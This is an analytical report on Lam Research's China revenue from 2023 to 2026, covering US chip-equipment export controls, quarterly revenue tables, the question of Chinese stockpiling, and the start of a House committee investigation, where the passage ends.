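# Lam Research's revenue from China and the surge in chip-equipment buying, 2023–2025

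## What does Lam sell, and which sales to China did the export rules leave open?

Lam Research, based in Fremont, California, sells chipmakers the machines they use to make computer chips in factories known as fabs. Lam, its American rivals Applied Materials and KLA, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan together hold an estimated 80 to 85% of the market, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee, which studies competition with China, obtained sales information from all five firms for a 2025 investigation.

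In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, but much of that equipment fell outside the rules. Lam could therefore still draw 48% of its revenue from China in the three months ending September 2023.

### What the machines do

Lam sells deposition, etch and cleaning machines for making chips. Chipmakers build circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, repeating a handful of steps hundreds of times. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of metal or insulator. A lithography machine, which Lam does not make, prints a pattern into a light-sensitive coating on top of the film. An etch machine then removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed, usually with a plasma (an electrically charged gas) inside a vacuum chamber. A cleaning machine clears away the residue before the next layer goes on.

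Each step gets harder as features shrink. Some etching has to cut straight down without widening the hole. NAND flash memory stacks its cells in layers, and the chipmaker must bore narrow holes through the whole stack. A hole 100 nanometres (nm) wide with a depth-to-width ratio of 30 to 1 is 3,000 nm deep. Other etching has to remove one material sideways while barely touching its neighbour. The most precise deposition method adds a fraction of an atomic layer at a time. At the smallest dimensions, a stray particle a few nm wide can short a circuit, which is why there is a market for cleaning equipment.

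Most of these machines are what the industry calls node-agnostic, meaning they aren't built for a particular chip generation. Lithography sets the width of a line, and engineers adjust the etch machine's gases, pressures, power levels and times to suit the job. Advanced chips also have many coarse layers, because only the transistors, their contacts and the lowest wiring carry the finest features. The wiring above is wider, and a less demanding machine can handle it. So a fab making chips for washing machines may well buy the same model as a fab making phone processors.

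### Mature and advanced nodes

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. The length no longer closely matches any measurement on the chip. When a company complained that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, the US export authority agreed and tied the term to figures in a 2016 industry roadmap.

That authority is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Its thresholds for an advanced chip first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and a chip needs to meet only one of them:

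- logic chips (processors and the like) at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, meaning transistors that rise off the surface of the silicon;
- NAND flash memory with 128 or more layers;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less.

Half-pitch measures how tightly memory cells pack together. The area of a DRAM cell equals the half-pitch squared, times a factor of 4, 6 or 8 that depends on the design. With a factor of 6, a cell at the 18-nanometre threshold covers 6 × 18², or 1,944 square nanometres.

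Everything on the other side of these lines is mature, or what BIS calls "legacy." For logic, people in the industry usually take this to mean 28 nm and above. The Select Committee adds a middle category, "foundational," for logic above 16/14 nm and up to 40 nm. A 28 nm plant is therefore "foundational" to the committee and "legacy" to BIS, so the meaning of a claim about "legacy" sales depends on which definition the writer is using.

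### Controls on tools and controls on buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first of the two export rules on 7 October 2022. It issued a revision a year later, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), most of which took effect on 17 November 2023. Both rules combine two mechanisms.

One set of controls applies to every buyer in China, whatever it makes. BIS lists certain tools by technical description, and exporters need a licence to send a listed tool there. The 2022 list was short and largely covered machines for depositing metals such as cobalt and tungsten. BIS did not add etch machines until the 2023 rule, which also added cleaning machines and many more kinds of deposition machines. BIS had controlled a broad class of plasma etchers until 2015, when it dropped the control because countries outside the main multilateral export regime were also selling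 them.

The new etch entries were narrower. One covers machines that etch directionally, but only if they have all three of these features: a pulsed radio-frequency power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately controlled temperature zones. Another covers machines for etching deep, narrow holes in insulating material. A third covers sideways etching that removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon, a process the newest transistor designs require.

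BIS also narrowed the list where it had unintentionally covered mature production. It rewrote one entry after a commenter pointed out that chipmakers had used the listed type of tungsten deposition at 90 nm and larger for more than two decades. It deleted another after learning that the machines described there were widely used at nodes such as 65 nm. In several entries, BIS replaced "capable of" with "designed for", a substantive concession because a versatile machine may be capable of advanced work without having been designed for it.

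The other mechanism depends on the buyer or the plant. Under the end-use control, an exporter needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, down to ordinary spare parts, if it knows the item will be used in chip production at a Chinese facility that makes advanced chips. If the exporter doesn't know whether the facility makes advanced chips, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment. BIS warned exporters against deliberate ignorance. A signed statement from the customer is good practice but is not conclusive.

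The Entity List names organisations that US agencies consider a threat to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need licences to supply them. Equipment firms wanted BIS to rely on names throughout, and several asked it to publish a list of the advanced fabs. BIS said it also preferred to use names and would keep adding them, but that the list would never be complete and companies would have to do their own checks.

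The rules also restrict support by "US persons", a term that covers American companies as well as citizens and permanent residents. They need a licence to ship, help to ship, install or service equipment for an advanced Chinese plant, even when the equipment is outside US jurisdiction. Without this restriction, an American firm could have supplied such plants from a foreign factory, or American engineers could have kept foreign machines running there. The 2023 revision exempted individuals working for companies with headquarters in the United States or allied countries, and it allowed servicing of listed foreign tools at plants that make no advanced chips. It did not extend the exemption for individuals to the companies themselves, including Lam, which is also a US person.

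In 2022 BIS estimated that the country-wide tool list would generate 50 extra licence applications a year, the end-use control on chip plants 25, and the US-person rule 5. It expected 1,600 for the advanced computing chips covered by the same rule. The three low numbers are consistent with a narrow rule, but BIS might also have expected few companies to apply because refusal was likely.

### One etch machine, three orders

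Suppose three Chinese-owned companies each order a Lam etch machine that meets none of the descriptions on the country-wide list. Such machines fall into a residual category, 3B991, and generally need no licence for export to China.

The first runs a 28 nm plant and appears on no list. Lam can ship without a licence if it knows the machine will be used only at a facility making mature chips. BIS confirmed this reading in 2023, when a commenter asked it to exclude 3B991 equipment from one of the end-use controls. The rule applies to each facility, which BIS interprets as the building. If the same company runs a 14 nm line in the same building, the 28 nm order needs a licence as well.

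Lam needs a licence to sell to a company on the Entity List, even if the plant makes nothing newer than 28 nm, because the requirement attaches to the buyer. A listed company can still buy equipment that the government approves, depending on the terms of its listing, which vary. SMIC, China's leading logic chipmaker, was listed in December 2020. According to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the restriction focused on equipment uniquely required for 10 nm and below. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes the licensing policy for SMIC as permissive and found that BIS later granted licences for equipment.

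The third company is unlisted but makes advanced chips in the plant where the machine will go. Lam needs a licence, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial. Under the 2023 rule, BIS instead presumes approval if a foreign-made machine outside US jurisdiction does the same job, or if the plant's owner is headquartered in the United States or an allied country. The 2022 rule had promised such owners only case-by-case review. A South Korean memory maker with an advanced plant in China was therefore in a far better position than a Chinese competitor.

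If the machine had been on the country-wide list, the first order would also have needed a licence. But BIS would have reviewed the application case by case, without a presumption of denial, because the plant itself raised no concern.

### What BIS was trying to stop

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately left some equipment sales to China open. Its 2022 rule targeted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own advanced chips. BIS said such chips supply the computing power for China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons and missile development, and for AI used in surveillance and repression. In 2023 it described its method as "a scalpel approach" and said it wanted to interfere with commercial trade no more than security required.

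The US had also long allowed sales of older equipment to China. CSIS traces this policy to well before the current controls and cites a 2002 government review that explicitly stated that advanced tools were for trusted allies and older ones for China. In 2022, according to CSIS, Washington tightened the limits on advanced tools and signalled that it would no longer raise the permitted level as the technology advanced.

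The rules did affect mature production in one way. BIS restricted exports of listed items for use in building chipmaking machines in China, including machines for mature nodes. Its reason was that "node-agnostic front-end tools" could erode the controls on advanced chips, so it understood in 2023 that a machine fit for a mature line might also serve an advanced one. It responded by making it harder for Chinese firms to build such machines. American firms could still sell their own machines to mature plants, with the end-use control as the safeguard. The Select Committee thinks that safeguard was not strong enough.

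### How to read Lam's China figure

Each quarter, Lam reports the percentage of its revenue from each region in a release and the dollar amounts in its 10-Q, the quarterly report US companies file with the securities regulator. It counts Taiwan separately from China. Its fiscal year ends in late June, so the September 2023 quarter is the first quarter of fiscal 2024.

In these tables, "China" covers all plants located in China, whether they belong to domestic companies or to foreign ones such as the South Korean memory makers. The published percentage does not separate the two groups or break sales down by node or buyer, so the 48% cannot be used to work out how much went to any of the three imaginary companies above.

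Lam books revenue from a machine when control passes to the customer, generally around shipment, which can be months after the order. A jump in revenue therefore reflects earlier buying decisions, made under the rules customers faced or feared at the time. The September 2023 quarter ended before the 2023 rule took effect, so the peak came under the 2022 controls alone.

Lam also splits its revenue by type. Systems revenue comes from new machines. Customer support revenue comes from spare parts, upgrades, service and the Reliant product line of older-generation equipment, some of it refurbished. Reliant machines are an obvious fit for mature plants, but systems revenue doesn't include them. The regional percentages cover both types of revenue, so part of the China figure is upkeep on machines that Lam sold years earlier. The export rules treat upkeep much as they treat machines. Parts for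 a tool at a mature plant with an unlisted owner can generally be shipped without a licence, while parts for an advanced plant need one.

China's share of Lam's revenue can rise even if sales there don't change. If Lam earns $1 billion in China and $3 billion elsewhere, China's share is 25%. If revenue elsewhere falls to $2 billion, the share rises to 33%. Memory makers outside China were cutting back sharply in 2023, so the dollar figures matter at least as much as the percentages.

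## How did China come to supply over 40 percent of Lam's revenue?

China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 30% in the September 2022 quarter to 48% a year later, mostly because Lam's sales everywhere else fell by about half. Sales to China rose only about 10% over that year. They dropped steeply after the October 2022 export rule cut off some of Lam's Chinese customers, then doubled in one quarter as other Chinese chipmakers bought machines for making older kinds of chips.

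The starting figure of 30% comes from Lam Research's release for September 2022, and the 48% comes from its *Form 8-K* (2023). The dollar figures below are China's share multiplied by Lam's revenue. Lam rounds the shares to whole percentages, so each dollar figure could be off by as much as $26 million.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue ($bn) | China share | China revenue ($bn) | Revenue elsewhere ($bn) |
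|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 5.07 | 30% | 1.52 | 3.55 |
| December 2022 | 5.28 | 24% | 1.27 | 4.01 |
| March 2023 | 3.87 | 22% | 0.85 | 3.02 |
| June 2023 | 3.21 | 26% | 0.83 | 2.37 |
| September 2023 | 3.48 | 48% | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| December 2023 | 3.76 | 40% | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| March 2024 | 3.79 | 42% | 1.59 | 2.20 |
| June 2024 | 3.87 | 39% | 1.51 | 2.36 |
| September 2024 | 4.17 | 37% | 1.54 | 2.63 |

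### What Lam expected to lose

On 19 October 2022, twelve days after the first rule came out, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, told analysts that the restrictions would reduce the company's revenue in calendar 2023 by $2.0 to $2.5 billion. That figure covered machines, spare parts and service, mainly for Chinese-owned companies making restricted chips, according to the transcript of Lam Research's *LRCX Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2022). Foreign companies with plants in China had received US authorisation to keep buying, so Lam kept those sales in its forecast. Doug Bettinger, the chief financial officer, expected revenue from China to be "significantly lower" the next year.

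Lam's revenue in calendar 2022 was $19.0 billion, so the forecast loss was 10% to 13% of that. TechNode gave a much higher figure in the headline of *Lam Research could lose 30% of revenue due to US chip restrictions* (2022), apparently because it confused the loss with China's share of Lam's sales.

Lam's sales to China fell as predicted, and by the June 2023 quarter they were 45% below their September 2022 level. They then rebounded, and Lam ended calendar 2023 with about $4.9 billion from China. Four quarters at the September 2022 pace would have brought in $6.1 billion. Subtracting the forecast $2 billion loss from the restrictions leaves $4.1 billion, roughly $0.8 billion less than Lam actually sold. This estimate is crude because Bettinger had said the forecast assumed some growth in 2023 that the rules would now prevent, and he declined to say how much.

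In October 2023, Lam's executives still estimated the lost sales at about $2 billion, in the same quarterly call that reported China's 48% share of revenue. The estimate measured what Lam would have sold to restricted customers without the rules, so new sales to other Chinese companies didn't reduce it.

Lam also misjudged whether other buyers would spend what the restricted customers no longer could. When an analyst asked about this in October 2022, Bettinger thought it probably wouldn't happen in 2023. By the following July, Archer was describing almost exactly that in Lam Research's *LRCX Q4 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), saying that China had shifted its focus to the areas where it could still invest.

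Lam's estimates for the whole industry also rose. It had expected worldwide spending on wafer fabrication equipment, the machines that build circuits on silicon wafers, to fall by more than 20% in 2023, from a little over $90 billion. It raised its estimate to about $75 billion in July and $80 billion in October. Both times it cited Chinese purchases, along with demand for AI-related memory in July and lithography machines in October.

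### Did China buy more, or did everyone else buy less?

Nearly all of the rise in China's share of Lam's revenue between September 2022 and September 2023 came from falling sales elsewhere. Sales to China grew by about $0.15 billion, while sales elsewhere fell by $1.74 billion. If sales elsewhere had held steady, China's share would have reached only 32%. With the same fall elsewhere but no growth in sales to China, the share would still have reached 46%.

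Compared with June 2023, however, China's share rose mostly because Chinese buying increased. China revenue doubled in three months, from $0.83 billion to $1.67 billion, while revenue elsewhere fell by another $0.56 billion. The increase in China revenue alone would have raised China's share from 26% to 41%, while the fall elsewhere alone would have raised it to 32%.

Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. The comparison with the September 2022 quarter shows that China was not buying far more from Lam than before the controls. The comparison with the June 2023 quarter shows what changed that summer, but June was the lowest quarter for China in the table, so headlines about a doubling measure from a low point.

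In the four quarters after the peak, Lam's revenue from China stayed between $1.50 billion and $1.59 billion, close to its level before the rules. China's share of total revenue stayed near 40% because revenue elsewhere was still well below its earlier level.

### Why sales outside China halved

In Lam Research's *LRCX Q1 2024 Earnings Call* (2023), Archer said China's share was so high partly because "other customers are not spending," and he singled out memory.

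Memory makers had built up more chips than they could sell, so they idled machines, postponed upgrades and bought very little new equipment until stocks came down. Lam was badly placed for this because memory had supplied 52% of its revenue from new machines in the September 2022 quarter. NAND flash alone had supplied 39%, or about $1.24 billion. A year later, that figure had fallen by three quarters to about $0.31 billion, or 15% of a smaller total.

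The slump also hit Lam's customer support revenue, which normally holds up when chipmakers stop buying new machines. This revenue dropped 25% over the year, to $1.43 billion, because idle machines don't wear out parts. Archer said that fabs had rarely, if ever, run at such low levels.

Memory explains only part of the decline outside China. Taiwan's share of Lam's revenue fell from 22% to 7% over the year, or from about $1.12 billion to $0.24 billion, which accounts for half of that decline. South Korea, home of the two largest memory makers, accounts for less than a fifth. Taiwan has memory plants too, but its largest chipmaker, TSMC, is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. In Lam Research (2023), a fuller transcript of the October 2023 call, Bettinger attributed that quarter's drop in the foundry share of sales to the timing of investment in the most advanced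 chips. Lam doesn't publish sales by region and chip type together, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of Taiwan's decline came from memory.

### What the Chinese customers were buying

Most of Lam's China revenue in the September 2023 quarter came from Chinese-owned companies, and much of it was for mature-node logic, which the rules largely did not restrict. In July, Archer had named cars and industrial equipment as typical markets for these chips. He said new fabs were appearing in China to compete for those markets.

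Lam could see some of this demand coming because customers had paid in advance. Lam records such payments as deferred revenue until it delivers the machine. In Lam Research's *LRCX Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), held that April, Bettinger said deferred revenue was $2 billion, about $500 million more than he had expected. The excess came from deposits by newer customers, mostly makers of mature-node logic chips, with what he called "a decent Chinese footprint." He expected most of the deposits to become revenue in the second half of the year. Part of the September jump had therefore been on Lam's books as deposits for at least two quarters.

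Chinese DRAM makers also increased their orders. DRAM rose from 9% of Lam's new-machine revenue in the June quarter (about $0.15 billion) to 23% in the September quarter (about $0.47 billion). Bettinger said China accounted for only part of the increase. Customers were also buying equipment for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors use. Unless sales to DRAM makers outside China fell, Chinese DRAM makers accounted for at most $0.32 billion of the $0.84 billion increase in China revenue. Mature logic is the most likely source of the rest.

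Lam also announced in April 2023 that the US government had clarified that it could ship certain products it had been holding back. The clarification didn't change the technical limits. Lam had been unsure how to determine whether some shipments fell within them, which was why it had given a range for its losses. Archer said in July that the shipments were for older types of memory. In October, Bettinger said the matter involved one customer's node that turned out to be permissible.

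Bettinger estimated that the clarification was worth "a few hundred million dollars" to Lam in 2023. It moved the expected loss to the bottom of the original range. Lam's China revenue rose by about $1.5 billion from the first half of 2023 to the second. Even if the clarification freed $500 million, the most the original range allows, it would account for only a third of that increase.

These pieces can't be added together. Archer said there was "a very large overlap" between the newly permitted Chinese shipments and the customer deposits, and some of the permitted shipments may also appear in the DRAM figures. Bettinger described the deposits as mainly for logic chips, while Archer later described the permitted shipments as memory. Lam hasn't fully reconciled the two descriptions in its public statements.

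### The same surge at other toolmakers

Lam's rivals had similar experiences, though the memory slump distorts their figures less. Applied Materials expected the October 2022 rule to cost it about $400 million in one quarter, according to S&P Global. A year later, Applied Materials (2023) reported quarterly revenue of $6.72 billion, unchanged from the year before, with 44% coming from China. Lam's total revenue had fallen by 31% over a similar period, but a shrinking total can't explain Applied's high share from China.

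KLA, which makes inspection machines, had prepared for a loss of up to $900 million in 2023. Export Compliance Daily's *KLA Said It Got 'Clarification' on US Chip Controls* (2023) reported that KLA, like Lam, heard from the government that spring and resumed some shipments. KLA also saw more investment than it had expected in older types of chips. At ASML, the Dutch lithography company, China accounted for 46% of machine sales from July to September 2023.

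Lam's own numbers understate the growth in Chinese demand, which extended well beyond Lam. Its China revenue was only 10% higher than a year earlier because the loss of restricted customers offset some of the rapid growth among the remaining ones.

### Was it stockpiling?

Stockpiling here means buying machines or parts earlier, or in greater number, than current production needs, for fear of losing access. Every new fab has to buy its machines before it makes any chips, so buying early doesn't by itself distinguish stockpiling from ordinary construction. The difference is that a stockpiler fears losing access or buys more equipment than its planned plants could use.

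Chipmakers in China had reason to fear further export restrictions. Washington had tightened its rules once and was openly considering doing so again, and the Netherlands and Japan had introduced their own controls. Chinese customs data show imports of about $26 billion of chipmaking equipment between January and July 2024, a record for those months. Press reports linked the total to companies buying ahead of further restrictions, though the import data alone cannot confirm that motive. Lam's China revenue in the first half of that year was about $3.1 billion, so most of the imported equipment came from other companies.

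The deposits and Lam's gross margin are both consistent with buyers being in a hurry. Gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, rose from 45.7% to 47.9% between the June and September 2023 quarters, excluding one-off items. Bettinger attributed the rise mainly to a favourable mix of customers and connected that mix with China. Buyers in a hurry might well accept higher prices. But neither fact is strong evidence of haste, because small new customers with less bargaining power than Samsung or TSMC might also accept higher prices, and a supplier might ask any unfamiliar customer for a deposit.

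In April 2023, Timothy Arcuri of UBS suggested to Archer that Chinese companies were "just taking what they can get" and investing heavily in older technology because the rules kept them from buying anything newer. Archer replied that the demand was real, since China could both make these chips and use them. He added that Lam assesses for itself whether a new customer has the technology and the means to go ahead. In July he said that Chinese customers were giving Lam long-term forecasts, and in October Bettinger said they were all presenting multi-year plans.

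Lam's executives had an interest in telling investors that the sales would last, so their statements should be treated with some caution. But they could tell whether plants were being built, and they weren't uniformly optimistic. Bettinger warned in October 2023 that the favourable mix might not continue into the next year, and he wouldn't predict whether Chinese investment would rise or fall.

There is less evidence that Chinese customers stockpiled spare parts. In October 2022 an analyst asked whether the restricted customers had been buying parts ahead of the rules. Archer said that customers everywhere, including China, had built up a little inventory because of supply shortages, but "not like a crazy amount." When China revenue doubled in the September 2023 quarter, Lam's worldwide revenue from new machines rose by 20%, while revenue from parts, service and older equipment fell by 5%.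 The memory slump could have masked a rush for parts in China.

Chinese companies' equipment purchases look more like part of a construction programme than one-off stockpiling. After the October 2023 rule took effect, Lam's China revenue slipped by about a tenth from its peak and then stayed level for a year. If Chinese companies had bought a year's worth of equipment to beat the rule, their orders should have collapsed. Lam Research (2024) was still reporting sustained investment by Chinese DRAM makers in the spring of 2024.

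Buyers may have kept hurrying because they feared another round of restrictions. Lam's accounts don't show whether customers put the machines to use. Chinese companies were most likely equipping plants they intended to run, but doing it sooner than they would have if they had trusted the supply to last.

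## Why did the share fall after 2024, and did it stay down?

China's share of Lam's revenue fell to 31% in the December 2024 quarter, climbed to 43% by September 2025, and has since moved between 26% and 35%. In dollars, Lam's sales to China dipped for only two quarters. They passed their 2023 peak in the June 2025 quarter and have stayed above it, but AI-driven demand elsewhere has kept China's share below its September 2023 level of 48%.

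The totals and shares below come from Lam's quarterly releases, from Lam Research (2025) to Lam Research (2026), except those for the latest quarter, which come from EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). EconoTimes also gives China revenue in dollars for that quarter, as does Zacks' *Will LRCX's China Revenue Drop Below 30% Hurt 2026 Growth Outlook?* for the September 2025 quarter. The other China figures are again the share multiplied by total revenue, accurate to within $34 million.

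| Quarter ending | Total revenue ($bn) | China share | China revenue ($bn) | Revenue elsewhere ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 4.38 | 31% | 1.36 | 3.02 |
| March 2025 | 4.72 | 31% | 1.46 | 3.26 |
| June 2025 | 5.17 | 35% | 1.81 | 3.36 |
| September 2025 | 5.32 | 43% | 2.28 | 3.04 |
| December 2025 | 5.34 | 35% | 1.87 | 3.47 |
| March 2026 | 5.84 | 34% | 1.99 | 3.86 |
| June 2026 | 6.72 | 26% | 1.75 | 4.97 |
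| September 2026 | 8.22 | 35% | 2.89 | 5.33 |

### Higher sales, smaller share

Between the September 2023 and September 2026 quarters, Lam's China revenue grew by 73%, from $1.67 billion to $2.89 billion, while its revenue elsewhere nearly tripled, from $1.81 billion to $5.33 billion. If revenue elsewhere had stayed flat, China's share would have been about 61% in the September 2026 quarter.

Lam attributes much of the growth to AI. On the October 2025 earnings call (Lam Research, 2025), Archer estimated that every extra $100 billion of investment in data centres leads to about $8 billion of spending on wafer fabrication equipment, because they need advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory and fast storage. Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of those processors, accounted for $0.24 billion of Lam's revenue in the September 2023 quarter. By June 2026 that figure had risen to about $1.8 billion,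 and Taiwan had overtaken China as Lam's largest region.

Memory makers, whose spending slump had inflated China's share in 2023, had also started buying again. According to Rivkin's *LAM Research (LRCX:NASDAQ)*, an investment firm's note on the June 2026 quarter, Lam's NAND revenue more than doubled in three months as customers upgraded their plants to make denser storage for data centres.

### The first fall and the December 2024 rule

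In October 2024, Lam predicted the first fall. Archer forecast that China's share would drop from 37% to about 30% in the December quarter, Hsiao reported in *Lam Research signals declining Chinese revenue*. Archer expected Chinese-owned chipmakers to spend less on equipment in the second half of 2024 than in the first. He described the lower share as a return to normal and still thought 2025 would be a decent year in China.

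BIS issued its next major rule on 2 December 2024, several weeks after that forecast. The rule added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory. It also extended US jurisdiction to some foreign-made equipment, including equipment bound for certain listed Chinese plants. Exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other allied countries were exempt from that extension, but exports from Malaysia, where Lam has a large factory, were not.

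BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time, but that number is a poor guide to how much business Lam lost. More than 100 of them were toolmakers, which compete with Lam more than they buy from it. Roughly twenty were chip companies, including SwaySure and Qingdao SiEn. BIS left out CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker.

Even if the rule caused the whole drop in Lam's Chinese sales, it would explain only about half of the fall in China's share. Between the September and December 2024 quarters, Lam's China revenue fell by about $0.19 billion and its revenue elsewhere rose by $0.39 billion. Either change alone would have lowered the share from 37% to about 34%. The other half of the fall came from the growth elsewhere. Quartz's *Lam Research Corporation (LRCX) reports earnings* (2025), a summary of Lam's quarterly filing, links that growth to spending by both NAND and DRAM makers.

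The rule probably didn't cause the whole drop in Chinese sales either. It came with less than four weeks left in the quarter. Lam's forecast of $4.0 to $4.6 billion in total revenue implied $1.29 billion from China, at 30% of the midpoint. Actual China revenue was slightly higher, at $1.36 billion. China revenue then rose to $1.46 billion in the March 2025 quarter, the first full quarter under the rule.

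Lam might have allowed for the rule in its October forecast, since journalists had been reporting planned restrictions for months. But Archer gave lower spending by Chinese chipmakers as the reason, and there is no sign in Lam's sales of a further loss after the rule came out. The rule may still have kept sales from recovering faster.

Stock Analysis' *Lam Research Corporation (LRCX)* (2025) gives China revenue of $6.21 billion for fiscal 2025, or 33.7% of the $18.44 billion total. A widely repeated figure of 37.4% doesn't fit those totals, because it would require about $6.9 billion from China. It also exceeds the highest quarterly share, 37%, which a full-year share can't do.

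### Why sales rebounded in 2025

Both foreign and Chinese-owned plants contributed to the rebound, at slightly different times. On the July 2025 earnings call (Lam Research, 2025), Bettinger said that multinationals' investment in China was at its highest since the December 2022 quarter. Chinese-owned companies still accounted for most of Lam's China revenue, and he mentioned their spending on mature nodes.

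On the same call, Archer raised Lam's estimate of worldwide equipment spending in 2025 from about $100 billion to $105 billion. He attributed the change mainly to Chinese-owned chipmakers and said his view of spending outside China was broadly unchanged. So nearly eight months after the December 2024 rule, Lam was seeing more Chinese demand than it had expected.

Lam's deferred revenue also rose by about $670 million in the June 2025 quarter because several newer customers paid in advance. Bettinger didn't say where these customers were based, but the pattern resembles early 2023, when deposits from new customers, many of them Chinese, preceded a jump in China revenue.

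In the September 2025 quarter, China revenue rose by $0.47 billion. On the October call, Bettinger said that multinationals' spending in China had held steady while sales to Chinese-owned customers grew. Foundries' share of Lam's new-machine revenue rose from 52% to 60%, which he credited to advanced plants as well as mature ones in China.

Lower revenue outside China also raised China's share. South Korea's share fell from 22% to 15% because of the timing of customers' projects. If revenue outside China had not fallen, China's share would have reached about 40% instead of 43%. Chinese buying therefore explains far more of the 2025 rebound than of the rise between September 2022 and September 2023.

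### The Affiliates Rule

BIS published a rule at the end of September 2025 that threatened some of these sales. Until then, Entity List restrictions generally applied to the named company but not to its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed chipmaker could set up an unlisted company to run a mature-node plant, and Lam could often supply that plant without a licence.

The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed organisations. Their stakes are added together, so a plant owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another falls under the rule. If a listed company owns at least half of a subsidiary, the rule covers both the subsidiary and any company that the subsidiary at least half owns. This matters in chipmaking because Chinese firms often build new plants through joint ventures with local-government investors.

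Three weeks after BIS published the rule, Archer said he expected it to cost Lam roughly $200 million in the December 2025 quarter and $600 million in calendar 2026. The $200 million was about 4% of the $5.2 billion in revenue that Lam forecast for the quarter. Bettinger said the newly restricted customers would have bought mostly in the first half of 2026.

BIS then suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule had been in force for only about six weeks, and Lam's December quarter still had seven weeks left. Lam Research (2026) reported revenue of $5.34 billion for the quarter, $0.14 billion above the midpoint of its forecast. Some of the $200 million may have come back, but the extra revenue could also have come from other customers.

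The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. A few days before, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the date to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension with the truce. BIS gave no reason for choosing two months instead of another year. It has not repealed the rule, which will take effect again in January unless BIS acts first.

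### The forecast for 2026

In October 2025 Archer also predicted that China would account for less than 30% of Lam's revenue in calendar 2026, citing the Affiliates Rule and strong growth in equipment spending worldwide.

China supplied about $6.6 billion of Lam's $20.8 billion in revenue over the first three quarters of 2026, or about 32%. Lam has forecast revenue of $8.6 billion for the December quarter. At that level, China's share for the quarter would have to be below about 25.5% to bring the full year under 30%, and the lowest share in the table is 26%.

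As Archer had predicted, Lam's revenue outside China grew; it was 47% higher in those three quarters than in the same part of 2025. But China revenue also grew, by 19%, and BIS had suspended the rule that Archer expected to hold it back. Subtracting the full $600 million from both China revenue and total revenue gives a share of 29.8%. This may subtract too much, since some of the loss might have fallen in the fourth quarter, but it suggests that the suspension could explain most or all of the gap between Archer's forecast and the actual share.

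China's share varied from quarter to quarter. In the June 2026 quarter, it fell to 26% as sales to Chinese-owned customers declined and sales to multinationals there grew, according to Rivkin. US government letters in April about Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry, may have contributed. The fall of about $0.24 billion in China revenue would by itself have lowered the share only from 34% to about 31%, so revenue growth elsewhere accounted for more of the drop.

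China revenue then jumped by about 65% in the September quarter. EconoTimes reports that Lam, in its filing for that quarter, said licensing requirements had reduced its revenue and might reduce it further, and warned of more foreign competition. As in 2023, strong sales are consistent with the claim of lost revenue, but they show that the remaining customers could more than make up for the restricted ones.

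### Did a slump follow the buying?

If Chinese companies had been stockpiling, Lam's sales to them should have fallen later by about as much as they had bought early, unless the companies' plans grew in the meantime.

Lam's China revenue averaged $1.56 billion a quarter from the September 2023 quarter through the September 2024 quarter. Over the next two quarters it fell short of that average by a combined $0.3 billion, about 4% of the revenue from the previous five quarters. It then rose well above the average. If early buying caused the dip, either there wasn't much of it or new demand quickly made up for it.

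Sales did not collapse after the second surge either. China revenue fell 18% in the quarter after its September 2025 high. By June 2026 it was 23% below that high, but still above every quarter of 2023 and 2024.

This is decent evidence against a one-off stockpile of machines, but it doesn't rule out that buyers kept ordering early. A slump should follow only when they stop, and the US government kept giving them reasons to continue. Growing demand could also have offset a drop in orders from companies that had bought ahead. The totals include foreign-owned plants, although Lam said Chinese-owned customers were still the majority in 2025.

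The September 2026 quarter is the most likely to include early buying. It ended six weeks before the Affiliates Rule was due to return, so companies with listed owners had a reason to buy before then. The MATCH Act, a proposed law to tighten equipment controls, gave others a reason to buy early. But Lam's deferred revenue had risen by only about $0.2 billion in the June 2026 quarter, less than a third of the increase before the 2025 jump, so there was less sign of customers rushing to pay deposits.

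If the deadline led customers to buy early, Lam's China revenue should fall sharply once the deadline passes. BIS's extension gives the same customers another two months to buy, so the drop might not appear until the March 2027 quarter.

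## Did the sales undercut the aims of the export controls?

All of the growth in Lam's China revenue between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024 came from companies that the US government had put on a restricted list by February 2025. Lam's sales very likely helped China build plants for older chips, which the rules allowed. The evidence that the sales helped China make AI chips is much weaker.

### What the House investigation found

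The investigation began in November 2024 with the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024). The committee asked Lam for its 30 largest customers in China, its export licence applications since January 2021, the number of machines it had shipped there by model, and the most advanced node each model could handle. Lam missed the 1 December deadline and an extension to 19 December. In a February 2025 letter to Archer, the committee threatened to compel an answer (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

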